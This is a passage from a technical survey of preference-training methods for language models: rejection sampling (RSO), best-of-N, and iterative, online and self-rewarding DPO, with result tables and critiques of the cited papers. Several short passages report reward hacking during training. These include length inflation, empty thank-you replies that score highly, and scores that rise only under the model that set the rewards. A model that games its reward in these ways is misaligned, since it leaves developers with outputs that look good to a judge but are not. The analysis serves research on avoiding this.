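2. Go through the pool and draw a random number u between 0 and 1 for each candidate. Keep the candidate if u is below exp((r − r_max) / β), and otherwise leave it in the pool.
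3. Stop as soon as eight candidates have passed.
4. If there are fewer than eight, remove the kept candidates from the pool and start another pass.

Every pass keeps at least the best remaining candidate. With only the four bicycle summaries in the pool and β at 0.5, the first pass is certain to keep D. If it keeps nothing else, the second pass measures rewards against C's 1.5. C is then certain to be kept, B's chance rises from 0.14 to 0.37, and A's rises from 0.02 to 0.05.

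The eight surviving candidates form four pairs, which the ranking model labels. The ranking model makes 63 comparisons per prompt to score the pool and four more to label the pairs, while a SLiC-HF tournament of eight candidates needs only seven. Liu and colleagues report that sampling and ranking still took less than 10% of total training time, partly because the ranking model outputs only one token.

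The proof that the kept responses follow the optimal policy assumes an infinite pool. With 64 candidates, the filter can raise a response's share by a factor of eight at most, because the response can't appear more times among the eight kept than it does in the pool. Matching the optimal policy therefore requires an acceptance rate of at least 1/8. The bicycle example meets this requirement with a rate of 22%.

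On real prompts, the acceptance rate may fall below the 12.5% needed to accept eight responses from a pool of 64 in one pass. Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, estimate this rate as exp(−g / β), where g is roughly the gap in reward between a typical sample and the best one. With a gap of 1 and β at 0.1, the sampler accepts about one response in 22,000. At RSO's β of 0.5, the same gap gives 13.5%, but a gap of 2 gives only 1.8%, or about one candidate in a pool of 64. The algorithm would still return eight responses, because each new pass makes acceptance easier, but they would be nearly the same as the eight highest-scoring candidates.

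### Best-of-N and the role of β

Most of the literature uses "rejection sampling" to mean choosing the highest-scoring candidates. Lambert describes it as generating responses, filtering them with a reward model and fine-tuning on the best ones, and lists WebGPT and Llama 2 Chat among the systems that used it. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, a 2025 paper, treats "rejection sampling" and "best-of-N" as two names for one method.

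The two methods are related through β. As β approaches zero, exp((r − r_max) / β) approaches zero for every response except the best, so each pass keeps only the best remaining candidate. One pass therefore gives best-of-64, and eight passes give the top eight. As β grows, every acceptance probability approaches 1, and the result is eight ordinary SFT samples. Liu and colleagues therefore interpret β as a measure of distrust in the reward model. It can be small if the reward model is accurate but should be larger if the model is unreliable.

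As the pool of candidates grows, best-of-N picks a winner from further out in the tail of the reward distribution. Statistical rejection sampling instead gets closer to a target distribution that depends on β but not on the size of the pool.

*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* points out that a small N is itself a form of regularization in best-of-N sampling. The KL divergence between best-of-N and the original policy can't exceed log N − (N − 1)/N, which is about 3.2 for N = 64. Reinforcement learning with PPO can take a policy past a KL divergence of 25, according to Xiong and colleagues. Liu and colleagues therefore overstate the difference between best-of-N and statistical rejection sampling when they argue that best-of-N invites reward hacking because it trusts the reward model "without any regularization".

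The best β still has to be found by experiment. On the Reddit summaries, Liu and colleagues tried 0, 0.05, 0.5 and 5, and 0.5 gave the highest win rate. The judge was the same ranking model that supplied the rewards, so one would expect the greediest selection to score highest, which makes the result for 0.5 more convincing.

### Whether the pairs have to come from the optimal policy

Liu and colleagues justify RSO by claiming that the maximum likelihood estimate of the optimal policy requires preference pairs sampled from that policy. Later papers repeat this claim, including the survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* and *Leveraging Robust Optimization for LLM Alignment under Distribution Shifts* (2025).

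Taken literally, the claim is wrong. The likelihood of a labelled pair is the probability of drawing these two responses times the probability that one is preferred to the other. Only the second factor contains the policy DPO is fitting, so the first has no effect on the estimate. Similarly, a researcher studying how the dose of a drug affects recovery can choose the doses freely. Liu and colleagues note that the preference formula doesn't depend on how the responses were distributed. But they call the task density estimation, which makes it sound like supervised fine-tuning, where a model copies a distribution and does need samples from it.

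Under the ideal conditions from the discussion of DPO, pairs from any source lead to the same policy. Real training has few labels and an imperfect model, so the source affects which comparisons the model gets right. The case for RSO is that it makes good use of a limited number of comparisons. In the bicycle example, sampling from the optimal policy gives over seven times as many C-D pairs as SFT sampling, but fewer than half as many A-D pairs (3% against 8%). It is therefore worse for learning how bad A is, but this is probably a good trade because the final policy will rarely write A.

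RSO's settings also depart from the theory. In the DPO derivation, the same constant β defines the optimal policy and appears in the loss, but Liu and colleagues use 0.5 in the filter and 0.05 in the loss, where they call it γ. With the bicycle rewards, the optimal policy for a loss at 0.05 writes D more than 99.9% of the time, while the filter's target policy writes D 45% of the time. They tuned each constant separately on Reddit, and the mismatched setting had a higher win rate than the two matched settings they tried, with both constants at 0.05 or both at 0.5.

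The filter also targets the policy that is optimal for the ranking model's rewards, which may not be optimal for people. On held-out dialogue comparisons, the ranking model matched human choices only 70% of the time, slightly less often than on Reddit. If it overrates a certain kind of response, the filter selects more of those responses and the labels then favor them.

### Three losses and three sources

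The main experiment combined three losses with three sources of pairs, on Reddit summaries and on the helpfulness part of Anthropic's dialogue dataset. The policy and the ranking model were the same sizes as in SLiC-HF. Liu and colleagues also tested two methods that select good samples and fine-tune on them. RAFT (reward-ranked fine-tuning) keeps the best sample for each prompt. ReST rescales the rewards to between 0 and 1 and keeps every sample above 0.7. Both methods can run for several rounds, but here each ran for only one.

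All figures in the table are win rates against the dataset's target responses. In the "reward model" columns, the judge is a separate PaLM 2-S model trained on the same human comparisons as the ranking model. The other judge is PaLM 2-L, prompted with a few written examples.

| Loss | Source of pairs | Reddit, reward model | Reddit, PaLM 2-L | Dialogue, reward model | Dialogue, PaLM 2-L |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
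| Fine-tuning (RAFT) | – | 68.51% | 53.77% | 40.00% | 24.99% |
| Fine-tuning (ReST) | – | 46.17% | 34.36% | 30.33% | 15.58% |
| DPO | Existing dataset | 76.09% | 67.72% | 36.13% | 24.01% |
| DPO | SFT samples | 78.14% | 69.02% | 58.65% | 39.56% |
| DPO | RSO | 82.22% | 71.86% | 59.15% | 40.98% |
| SLiC hinge | Existing dataset | 79.76% | 60.54% | 27.56% | 15.69% |
| SLiC hinge | SFT samples | 80.19% | 67.34% | 54.55% | 30.66% |
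| SLiC hinge | RSO | 84.40% | 69.26% | 55.22% | 32.56% |
| Hinge with reference model | Existing dataset | 76.43% | 66.63% | 37.23% | 22.89% |
| Hinge with reference model | SFT samples | 76.57% | 68.46% | 56.55% | 35.96% |
| Hinge with reference model | RSO | 83.45% | 70.84% | 57.75% | 38.58% |

RSO came first under every loss, on both datasets and with both judges. Its lead over SFT samples was small, between 1.4 and 2.8 points as judged by PaLM 2-L. The gap between the existing dialogue pairs and SFT samples was far larger, at 13 to 16 points.

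The larger gap, between the existing pairs and SFT samples, is harder to interpret because, as with SLiC-HF, the labeller and the prompts change along with the source of the responses. The SFT and RSO runs share the SFT model, prompts, ranking model, loss and number of pairs, with eight responses and four pairs per prompt. They differ only in whether the eight responses are ordinary samples or are selected by rejection sampling from a pool of 64, so the comparison between them is one of the better-controlled comparisons of candidate sources from the period.

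The survivors resemble the optimal policy's responses and also have higher rewards than ordinary samples, so it is still unclear why they work better. Setting β to 0, which kept the eight highest-scoring candidates, did worse than setting it to 0.5. This suggests that raising the rewards as far as possible isn't the whole explanation.

The ranking of the loss without a reference model also depends on the judge. On Reddit, the SLiC hinge loss with RSO pairs got the highest score from the ranking model, 93.36%, but PaLM 2-L rated both of the other losses higher. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign of reward hacking.

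RAFT and ReST did poorly in comparison. With the DPO loss, training on pairs from the SFT model beat RAFT by about 15 points on both datasets according to PaLM 2-L, although both methods used the same ranking model. SLiC-HF had shown a similar advantage for learning from pairs over imitating the best samples. RAFT and ReST might have done better with the repeated rounds they were designed for.

### Using all 64 samples

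RSO draws 64 responses and trains on eight of them. When Liu and colleagues trained on all 64 in their tournament experiments on Reddit, using only the first round, the PaLM 2-L win rate was 3 points below RSO's 71.86%. RSO's advantage over training on eight SFT samples therefore can't come simply from having more responses to draw on.

A full tournament among the 64 responses nearly matched RSO, at 71.08%, which makes sense because a tournament also filters responses. The two methods need a similar number of comparisons from the ranking model, 67 for RSO and 63 for the tournament. RSO's practical advantage is that it gets a similar result from four training pairs per post instead of 63.

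Adding a tournament to RSO's eight responses didn't help. The win rate rose from 92.37% to 93.35% according to the ranking model but fell from 71.86% to 71.69% according to PaLM 2-L. Once rejection sampling has removed most of the weak responses, favoring the highest-scoring ones even more seems to raise the win rate only when the model that assigned the scores is also the judge.

### Larger models and another task

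The differences between sources shrank on Reddit when Liu and colleagues trained an 11-billion-parameter policy with the DPO loss. With PaLM 2-L as the judge, the win rates were 85.03% for existing pairs, 85.66% for SFT samples and 86.01% for RSO, and a spread of about one point gives little reason to choose one source over another. On dialogue, the win rates were 52.80%, 66.79% and 70.26%, and RSO's lead over SFT samples grew to about 3.5 points with the larger policy.

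They also tested transfer from Reddit posts to CNN/DailyMail news articles. The policy started from the Reddit SFT model and used no summaries or human preferences from CNN/DailyMail. For SFT sampling and RSO, the SFT model wrote summaries of CNN/DailyMail articles, and a ranking model trained on Reddit preferences labelled them. Direct training used only the Reddit pairs. With the DPO loss, win rates against the reference summaries, as judged by PaLM 2-L, were 37.36% for direct training, 38.63% for SFT samples and 39.71% for RSO. RSO also led SFT samples by 1.6 to 2.3 points with the other two losses. The filter can evidently help on prompts from a new domain, though all the models lost to the reference summaries more often than they won.

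### What human raters preferred

For the human evaluation, raters on Amazon Mechanical Turk compared three responses to each prompt, each from a model trained on a different source of pairs. They scored each response from 1 to 5 and picked the best. Three of the 47 raters judged each item, and a majority vote decided the winner. The percentages in each row don't add up to 100 because some votes produced no winner.

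| Task and loss | Existing dataset | SFT samples | RSO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reddit, DPO | 21% (3.84) | 10% (3.74) | 48% (4.02) |
| Reddit, hinge with reference model | 21% (3.80) | 11% (3.68) | 46% (3.97) |
| Dialogue, DPO | 15% (3.04) | 22% (3.21) | 31% (3.37) |
| Dialogue, hinge with reference model | 13% (3.33) | 22% (3.56) | 33% (3.60) |

The numbers in brackets are average quality scores. RSO won all four tests, and on Reddit raters chose it more than four times as often as SFT samples. RSO did much better with raters than in the PaLM 2-L evaluation, but the difference in average quality is modest, at 0.28 points on the five-point scale for the DPO loss. A model can win a large share of the votes by being slightly better on most prompts.

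Human raters and automatic judges disagreed about SFT samples on Reddit. PaLM 2-L slightly preferred them to the existing pairs, but human raters chose them only half as often as the existing pairs. On dialogue, both human raters and PaLM 2-L preferred the SFT samples. The model's own samples therefore had no general advantage over the existing pairs in this study, at least without the filter.

The paper gives no margins of error for these percentages and doesn't report response lengths. Length affected the human tests of SLiC-HF, so some of the 48% may reflect length rather than better content.

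### Replication and multi-step sampling

Xiong and colleagues ran RSO in a separate project, with a three-billion-parameter Open-LLaMA model and prompts from Anthropic's dialogue dataset. They used a larger reward model, UltraRM-13B, instead of human judges to label about 77,000 pairs of responses written by a fine-tuned Open-LLaMA model. They trained the DPO baseline directly on these pairs. For RSO, they trained another reward model to choose and label new samples.

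| Training | Average reward | Preferred to DPO by UltraRM | Preferred to DPO by GPT-4 | Average reward, UltraFeedback prompts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SFT | 0.27 | – | – | −0.21 |
| DPO | 2.15 | – | – | 1.71 |
| RSO | 2.25 | 54% | 53% | 1.89 |
| Multi-step RSO | 2.59 | 63% | 57% | 2.41 |

RSO's advantage over DPO is small here. The existing pairs came from a model very similar to the SFT model, so this baseline resembles SFT sampling more than direct training on the Reddit dataset. The DPO baseline also used the judge's own labels, while RSO relied on a learned approximation of them. RSO's small gain despite that disadvantage is consistent with its modest lead over SFT samples in the Google experiments. GPT-4's 53% is too close to 50% to be strong evidence by itself.

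The multi-step version raises the acceptance rate by moving from the SFT model to the optimal policy through a series of intermediate policies with decreasing values of β. Each step samples from the previous step's policy, so the filter never has to change the distribution much. For the example that accepted one response in 22,000, 11 steps would raise the acceptance rate to about 40% per step. On both sets of prompts, the multi-step version gained more over plain RSO than plain RSO had gained over DPO. But it also trained in several rounds on samples from newer policies, so the gain may have come partly from fresher candidates.

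### Later variations

In a preliminary test, *Leveraging Robust Optimization for LLM Alignment under Distribution Shifts* uses a much smaller pool, keeping four of eight responses per prompt. A filter that keeps half its pool can at most double any response's share. The candidates also came from Alpaca, while the model being trained was Mistral. The accepted responses would therefore approximate those of an improved Alpaca, whereas RSO's derivation assumes that training starts from the SFT model that supplies the samples.

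*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) sets the acceptance threshold more safely. It combines several trained policies by taking the minimum of their adjusted probabilities for each response, then samples from the result at the time of use. RSO estimates r_max from 64 samples, whereas this method requires a source of samples for which the acceptance ratio can never exceed 1. It needs log(1/δ) draws divided by the sum of these minimums, where δ is the allowed chance of failure. With a sum of 0.1 and δ at 5%, that is 30 draws. It needs more draws for prompts on which the policies disagree, because few responses have a high probability under all of them.

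*Ada-RS* (2026), a method for teaching models when to think at length, applies the acceptance rule to pairs of responses. It keeps a pair with probability exp((Δ − Δ_max) / β), where Δ is the difference in reward between the two responses and Δ_max is the largest such difference for the prompt, and then trains with DPO. With the four bicycle rewards and β at 0.5, it would always keep D with A, the best and worst summaries, and would keep D with C only 5% of the time, because it favors pairs with clear differences in quality. RSO rarely accepts A and often pairs D with C, because it favors responses that the finished policy is likely to write.

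## Drawing new candidates during training

RSO uses the SFT model's samples to approximate the finished policy's responses. A simpler way to get such responses is to train for a while and then sample from the policy again. BRIO-Loop did one round of this in 2022. Since late 2023, researchers have built resampling into DPO training, either in a few large rounds or at every update.

### Iterative DPO and online DPO

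Iterative DPO alternates between generating a large batch of pairs and training on it. Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF Workflow*, published an open recipe in which each round has these steps:

1. Sample several responses to each of a new set of prompts from the current policy.
2. Score every response with a reward model.
3. Pair the best response to each prompt with the worst, and drop the pair if the two are the same.
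4. Train the policy on the pairs with the DPO loss, then go back to step 1.

In the first round, the current policy is the SFT model, so that round is ordinary sample-and-rank. Only later rounds add responses the SFT model would rarely write.

Online DPO shortens each round to a single update. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, use these steps:

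1. Draw two responses to a prompt from the current policy.
2. Ask another language model which response is better.
3. Update the policy once with the DPO loss on that pair, then go back to step 1 with a new prompt.

Each update uses a batch of 128 prompts. The policy's parameters determine which responses it writes, but the gradient is computed with the pair as fixed text. An online update is therefore the same calculation as an offline one, applied to a newer pair.

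Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, ran iterative DPO with the policy as its own labeller. The three projects chose different settings:

| | Dong and colleagues | Yuan and colleagues | Guo and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompts | 20,000 per round from public datasets | New ones each round, written by Llama 2 Chat | 128 per update from the preference dataset |
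| Responses per prompt | 8 or 16 | 4 | 2 |
| Temperature | Half at 1.0, half at 0.7 | 0.7, nucleus threshold 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Labeller | Fixed reward model | The policy itself | A larger language model |
| Pairing | Best with worst | Best with worst, no ties | The two responses drawn |

Dong and colleagues give the number of responses as 8 when describing the pairing but 16 when describing the data. They chose a reward model over a pairwise ranking model because it needs only one score per response.

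Each round also needs a reference model. Dong et al. and Xiong et al. use the SFT model in every round, while others use the policy from the previous round. With a fixed reference, every round has the same optimal policy, which gives each response its SFT probability times exp(r / β), rescaled. With a moving reference, each ideal round multiplies the probabilities by exp(r / β) again, so after T rounds they are the SFT probabilities times exp(Tr / β), rescaled. This is the optimal policy for a penalty of β/T with the SFT model as the reference.

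The four bicycle summaries have rewards of 2, 1.5, 1 and 0. With β set to 1 and the SFT model as a fixed reference, ideal training gives the best summary a probability of 26% after every round. With a moving reference, its probability is 26% after the first round, 45% after the second and 62% after the third, and it keeps rising towards 100%. For this reason, Xiong and colleagues liken the moving version to methods that maximize reward with no penalty for drift.

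### Online AI feedback

Guo and colleagues compared online and offline training for three losses: DPO, SLiC with a reference model, and IPO (identity policy optimization). The IPO loss is

(Δ(y+) − Δ(y−) − 1 / (2β))²

so it asks for a gap of a fixed size and penalizes the policy for overshooting. With their settings, IPO aims for a gap of 0.5, while the SLiC loss reaches zero only at a gap of 500. If resampling helps under both, the benefit is unlikely to depend on the details of the loss.

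The policy was PaLM 2-XS, the smallest model in Google's PaLM 2 family, and PaLM 2-L labelled the online pairs. The annotator saw each pair in both orders, and the researchers averaged its scores to cancel out any preference for the response in first place. The offline runs used the existing human-labelled pairs for the same prompts. Human raters then compared the online and offline models:

| Task and loss | Online better | Tie | Offline better | Quality, online | Quality, offline |
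| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reddit summaries, DPO | 63.74% | 28.57% | 7.69% | 3.95 | 3.46 |
| Reddit summaries, IPO | 64.81% | 31.48% | 3.71% | 3.84 | 2.93 |
| Reddit summaries, SLiC | 71.43% | 26.98% | 1.59% | 3.85 | 3.23 |
| Helpful dialogue, DPO | 58.60% | 21.20% | 20.20% | 4.08 | 3.44 |
| Harmless dialogue, DPO | 60.26% | 35.90% | 3.84% | 4.41 | 3.57 |

These differences are large, but the offline and online runs had only their prompts in common. The labeller changed from people to PaLM 2-L, and the online runs always had new pairs to train on. Offline DPO's win rate on the Reddit task fell sharply after about 3,500 updates. At 128 pairs per update, that is 448,000 pairs, or about seven passes over the dataset if the run used all 64,832 released comparisons. Some of the fall may come from this repetition, which would hurt performance even if the pairs were recent.

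Guo and colleagues also repeated the online DPO runs on Reddit with smaller annotators. The table shows how often Gemini Pro, another Google model, preferred the online model's summary.

| Annotator | Against SFT | Against offline DPO | Against RLHF |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PaLM 2-XS, same size as the policy | 82.31% | 35.80% | 50.44% |
| PaLM 2-S | 86.93% | 46.71% | 63.89% |
| PaLM 2-L | 95.24% | 82.12% | 87.46% |

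With either of the smaller annotators, human raters judged online DPO worse than offline DPO. The gap was smaller with the XS annotator, where the online model scored 3.41 and the offline model 3.46. The large gains in the first table therefore required a strong annotator as well as fresh candidates. On helpful dialogue, though, a PaLM 2-S policy trained online with the XS annotator beat its offline counterpart 59.44% of the time, so a weak annotator doesn't always cancel the benefit.

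Another run kept the online sampling fixed and changed only the labeller, replacing PaLM 2-L with a reward model. The resulting policy won less than 30% of comparisons with the original. Guo and colleagues suspect that a frozen reward model becomes less reliable as the policy's responses drift from those the reward model was trained on. *Direct Advantage Regression* (2025) found that language models agree with people more often when they score responses separately than when they choose between two, so pairwise comparison may not be the best way to use an annotator.

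### Training in rounds

Xiong and colleagues argue on theoretical grounds for using a few large rounds. As Dong and colleagues restate the result, getting within ε of the best policy takes on the order of d rounds of d/ε² pairs each, where d measures the complexity of the reward. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, d is the number of features. Halving the error therefore takes four times as many pairs per round but, apart from logarithmic factors, no more rounds.

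The proof assumes that one response in each pair comes from the current best policy and the other from a policy chosen to explore where the reward is most uncertain. Nobody knows how to compute that uncertainty for a language model. Dong and colleagues instead pair the best and worst of several samples, reasoning that two very different responses should be informative.

Xiong and colleagues started from the SFT model behind Zephyr and reached a 34.79% win rate on AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 compares a model's answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo. This beat many larger models, but those models were trained with different labellers, prompts and amounts of data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of new candidates.

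Dong and colleagues report an offline baseline for their recipe. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B themselves, then trained it for three rounds with a reward model built from public preference data. The AlpacaEval 2 figures below adjust for response length. Arena-Hard is a set of difficult user requests, and a language model judges the responses there too.

| Training | AlpacaEval 2 | MT-Bench | Arena-Hard |
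| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SFT | 10.2 | 7.69 | 5.6 |
| Offline DPO | 22.5 | 8.17 | 22.4 |
| Iterative DPO | 31.3 | 8.46 | 29.1 |

They don't specify in the main text which pairs the offline baseline used or who labelled them. The table shows that the whole recipe works, but we can't tell from it how much of the 8.8-point lead on AlpacaEval 2 comes from resampling.

The recipe also saves training time by starting each round from the last round's policy. Restarting from the SFT model each round and training on all the pairs so far would mean using 20,000, then 40,000, then 60,000 pairs. Training on only the new pairs would halve the total. Dong and colleagues report that starting from the last round's policy halved the training time with no loss of performance.

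Yuan and colleagues wanted the labeller to improve along with the policy, so they used one model as both. They fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of how to grade a response out of 5. In each round, the model wrote four responses to each new prompt and graded each one three times, and the researchers averaged the grades. This gave 3,964 pairs for the first round of DPO and 6,942 for the second.

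| Model | AlpacaEval 2, no length adjustment | Agreement with human rankings | Average response length |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| After fine-tuning | 9.94% | 78.7% | 1,092 |
| After one round of DPO | 15.38% | 80.4% | 1,552 |
| After two rounds of DPO | 20.44% | 81.7% | 2,552 |

The two rounds improved the model's agreement as a judge by 3 points, although no new grading examples were added after fine-tuning. The human-derived grading examples had contributed 13.6 points. The labeller, the prompts and the number of pairs all changed between rounds, and there was no offline DPO run for comparison. A second round on the old pairs, or with the first round's judge, would have helped to separate the effects of these changes.

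### How often to refresh the samples

Many schedules fall between generating all candidates in one phase and generating new ones at every update. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues tested several in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*. One copy of the model generated candidates while another trained, and the researchers copied the new weights to the first every s updates, so training with s = 1 is fully online. In their offline runs, the starting model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, generated all the candidates. Unlike in the Google experiments, the offline pairs therefore came from an earlier version of the model being trained. *RLHF Workflow* refreshed its samples roughly every 300 updates.

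The researchers used mathematics and chat tasks. For mathematics, a program checked the final answers, and the researchers paired a random correct response with a random incorrect one. They skipped prompts whose responses were all correct or all incorrect. For chat, they took 1,000 real user prompts and paired the response that a fixed reward model scored highest with the one it scored lowest. The mathematics columns in the table give accuracy, and GPT-4o judged the chat benchmarks.

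| Refresh interval | Math500 | NuminaMath | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No training | 47.4 | 33.9 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Never | 53.7 | 36.4 | 39.4 | 38.2 |
| Every 100 updates | 58.9 | 39.3 | – | – |
| Every 10 updates | 57.2 | 39.4 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
| Every 5 updates | – | – | 58.5 | 49.8 |
| Every update | 58.7 | 39.6 | 62.8 | 50.4 |

Any refreshing was much better than none. On the mathematics problems, refreshing every 100 updates did as well as refreshing at every update, within the margin of error. In chat, the effect depended on the judge. With GPT-4o as judge, refreshing every 10 updates scored 7 points lower on Arena-Hard than refreshing at every update, but with an older version of GPT-4 the difference was under 1 point.

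This is the best-controlled evidence on the question, particularly for chat, where the starting model, prompts, labeller and reference model stayed the same. In the mathematics runs, however, the researchers refreshed the reference model along with the samples for semi-online and online training but kept it fixed for offline training, so the 5-point gap between offline and online on Math500 reflects both changes.

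For chat, Lanchantin and colleagues found an interval of 100 updates too unstable to use. A likely reason is that β was 0.01, compared with 0.1 for mathematics. A lower β weakens the penalty and lets the policy move further with each update, so its old samples go out of date sooner. If that is right, no fixed number of updates will suit every project, and it would make more sense to draw new candidates after the policy has drifted by a certain amount.

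They also compared online DPO with GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a reinforcement learning method that rewards each response according to how far it scores above the average for its prompt. GRPO scored 58.1 on Math500 and 59.1 on AlpacaEval 2, close to the scores of DPO with fresh or nearly fresh samples. They cite a finding from *BPO* that occasional refreshing can beat fully on-policy DPO if the reference model is updated often enough.

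*Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) reports that iterative DPO consistently had a higher win rate against the SFT model than offline DPO did, and aims to reduce the expense of repeated generation and labelling. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) reports that, over three runs with different random seeds, online DPO, IPO and SLiC all needed much longer training than its own method.

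### Longer responses

A labeller's biases can shape the policy further with each round. Length bias is the easiest to measure. The self-rewarding model's responses more than doubled in length over two rounds, and Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that this may have helped its win rate.

Dong and colleagues traced the same problem to the reward model. They sampled several responses per prompt and measured the correlation between length and reward, which averaged 0.06 for their own reward model and 0.19 for UltraRM-13B, the reward model that Xiong and colleagues had used to compare RSO with DPO. They then ran the full recipe with each reward model as the labeller, and once more with their own model's rewards reduced by 0.001 per character, or one point per 1,000 characters.

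| Labeller | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard | Average length |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Own reward model | 31.3 | 29.1 | 656 |
| Own reward model with length penalty | 38.1 | 22.1 | 382 |
| UltraRM-13B | 20.7 | 24.3 | 745 |

The more biased labeller led to longer responses, and the penalty cut the average length by over 40%. Whether the penalty improved the model depends on the benchmark. Dong and colleagues suspect that Arena-Hard favours longer responses, because the verbose UltraRM model also beat the concise one there.

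Length can also be controlled by using an annotator that reads instructions. Guo and colleagues asked theirs to prefer helpful and short responses, then helpful and very short ones. The policy's average response fell from about 120 tokens to 90 with the first instruction and 40 with the second, and human quality scores fell from 4.08 to 3.72 and 3.26. The model with the shortest responses still scored above the SFT model's 3.19. Length doesn't explain all of the online model's advantage on the Reddit task, since raters still preferred its summaries to offline ones of similar length.

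Lanchantin and colleagues also saw chat responses grow longer. They did not change the rewards, but picked the checkpoint with the highest reward after adjusting for length. On mathematics problems, some of their runs collapsed toward short responses. The starting model's short answers were more often correct than its long ones, so the chosen responses tended to be short, and the policy learned to write less and less until its accuracy fell. This happened when the reference model stayed fixed and training moved quickly. Refreshing the reference model prevented the collapse, and in stable runs the responses slowly grew longer. This is a little surprising, because refreshing the reference model should in theory weaken the penalty on drift.

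### Errors in the labels

Repeated sampling from the policy can also turn up responses that the labeller overrates. In the RRHF experiments, sampling every 32 updates led to empty messages of thanks that received high rewards. Most cases are less obvious. Dong and colleagues could raise their AlpacaEval 2 score from 31.3 to 44.84, but the model then did much worse on academic tests, so they chose the final model partly by reading its answers to random prompts.

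Lanchantin and colleagues found that training on a narrow set of prompts can make a model worse at other tasks. Online DPO on chat prompts alone raised the AlpacaEval 2 score from 32.0 to 62.8 but lowered Math500 accuracy from 47.4% to 35.0%. Training on chat prompts together with math prompts that had checkable answers, using the same reward model, raised the AlpacaEval 2 score to 65.6 and Math500 accuracy to 57.3%.

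Self-rewarding has no outside check. Several standard benchmark scores fell in both rounds of DPO, though Yuan and colleagues describe the scores as roughly maintained. Accuracy fell from 57.51% to 54.51% and then 53.13% on the science questions of ARC-Challenge, and from 60.27% to 59.29% and then 57.70% on grade-school mathematics. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, stayed level. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) describes existing self-rewarding methods as poor at mathematics and has the model judge individual steps of its reasoning.

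*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses a simplified version in which a response's reward is its log-probability under the current policy, and the current policy is also the reference model. In the ideal solution with β at 1, each round squares the probabilities and rescales them. The bicycle summaries show what can go wrong:

| Summary | SFT model | After one round | After two rounds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
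| D (best) | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.003 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| A (worst) | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.72 |

This kind of training makes a model more confident in responses it already considers likely. That helps if the most likely responses are the best ones, but otherwise it makes the original mistake worse. The written grades in Yuan and colleagues' experiments carry more information than a log-probability, but a blind spot shared by the judge and the writer would have a similar effect.

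Meta-Rewarding, a later method, trains the judge too. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), the method's developers worried that if the judge stopped improving, it could give the policy less useful feedback and make reward hacking more likely. Their model writes responses, grades them, and then grades its own grading, which produces preference pairs for the judging task. The method includes a separate correction for length.

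### Less variety

As the policy improves, its samples also become more alike. Lanchantin and colleagues measured the entropy of the next-token distribution, which falls as the model concentrates its probability on fewer tokens. On mathematics problems, entropy fell substantially in every run with refreshed samples, under both DPO and GRPO, even when response length was stable. It fell less in chat. The offline run showed no fall, but its entropy was measured on the starting model's responses, so the measurement could not have detected one.

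Low variety is a problem because this kind of training needs responses that differ. If the responses to a mathematics problem are all correct or all wrong, there is no pair to train on. Nearly identical responses also form the kind of pair that Razin and colleagues linked to likelihood displacement.

Several remedies had little effect. Adding a reward for entropy to the loss did not reliably keep entropy stable at any of the four strengths that Lanchantin and colleagues tried. Pairing every correct response with every incorrect one, instead of using one random pair, made no substantial difference to performance. A fine-tuning term on the chosen response, the usual remedy for displacement, also made no substantial difference, though the chosen responses were not losing much probability in these runs anyway. Sampling at two temperatures, as in *RLHF Workflow*, should produce more varied candidates,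 but Dong and colleagues don't report a single-temperature run for comparison.

### What each schedule costs

Published recipes suggest that online training does not need far more responses than a single round of sampling. The table counts the responses in SLiC-HF's sample-and-rank, in *RLHF Workflow* at 16 per prompt, and in online AI feedback up to update 4,000, about where it overtook offline DPO on the Reddit task.

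| Recipe | Generation phases | Responses per phase | Total responses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SLiC-HF sample-and-rank | 1 | 936,000 | 936,000 |
| *RLHF Workflow* | 3 | 320,000 | 960,000 |
| Online AI feedback | 4,000 | 256 | 1,024,000 |

The totals are almost the same, but SLiC-HF can generate all its responses in parallel, whereas online AI feedback has to finish 256 responses and their labels before each of 4,000 successive updates. A single slow response can delay the whole batch.

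Online training also needs more models running at once. Lanchantin and colleagues used 32 GPUs for training and another 8 for inference, and sent new weights directly from the training GPUs to the inference GPUs. The reference model has to score each new pair as it arrives, so its log-probabilities can no longer be computed once in advance. Lambert credits much of DPO's popularity to the low cost of training without a reward model or online sampling, and online DPO loses much of that advantage.

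Labelling can take more compute than generation. A reward model outputs a number for each response, while the self-rewarding model writes a justification of up to 100 words each time it grades one. Yuan and colleagues graded each of four responses three times, so they needed 12 written judgements to get one pair. Online AI feedback needs only two annotator calls per pair, but its best results came from an annotator much larger than the model being trained.

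Refreshing every few updates recovers some of the lost speed. With an interval of 10, the generator can work on the prompts for the next 10 updates at once, and the labeller can label each response as soon as it is finished. The time saved grows with the interval and matters most when responses are slow to generate. Lanchantin and colleagues suggest this schedule for agents, which could keep training while long attempts at a task are still running. OffSeeker avoided such waits by sampling only once.

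## Why a model's own recent samples can help

Online training often outperforms offline training even when every label comes from the same human judgements. In the usual online set-up, a reward model learns from a fixed set of human-labelled pairs and then labels the policy's new responses. The advantage is surprising because these labels add no new information about what people prefer, so an offline method could in principle learn just as much from the original pairs.

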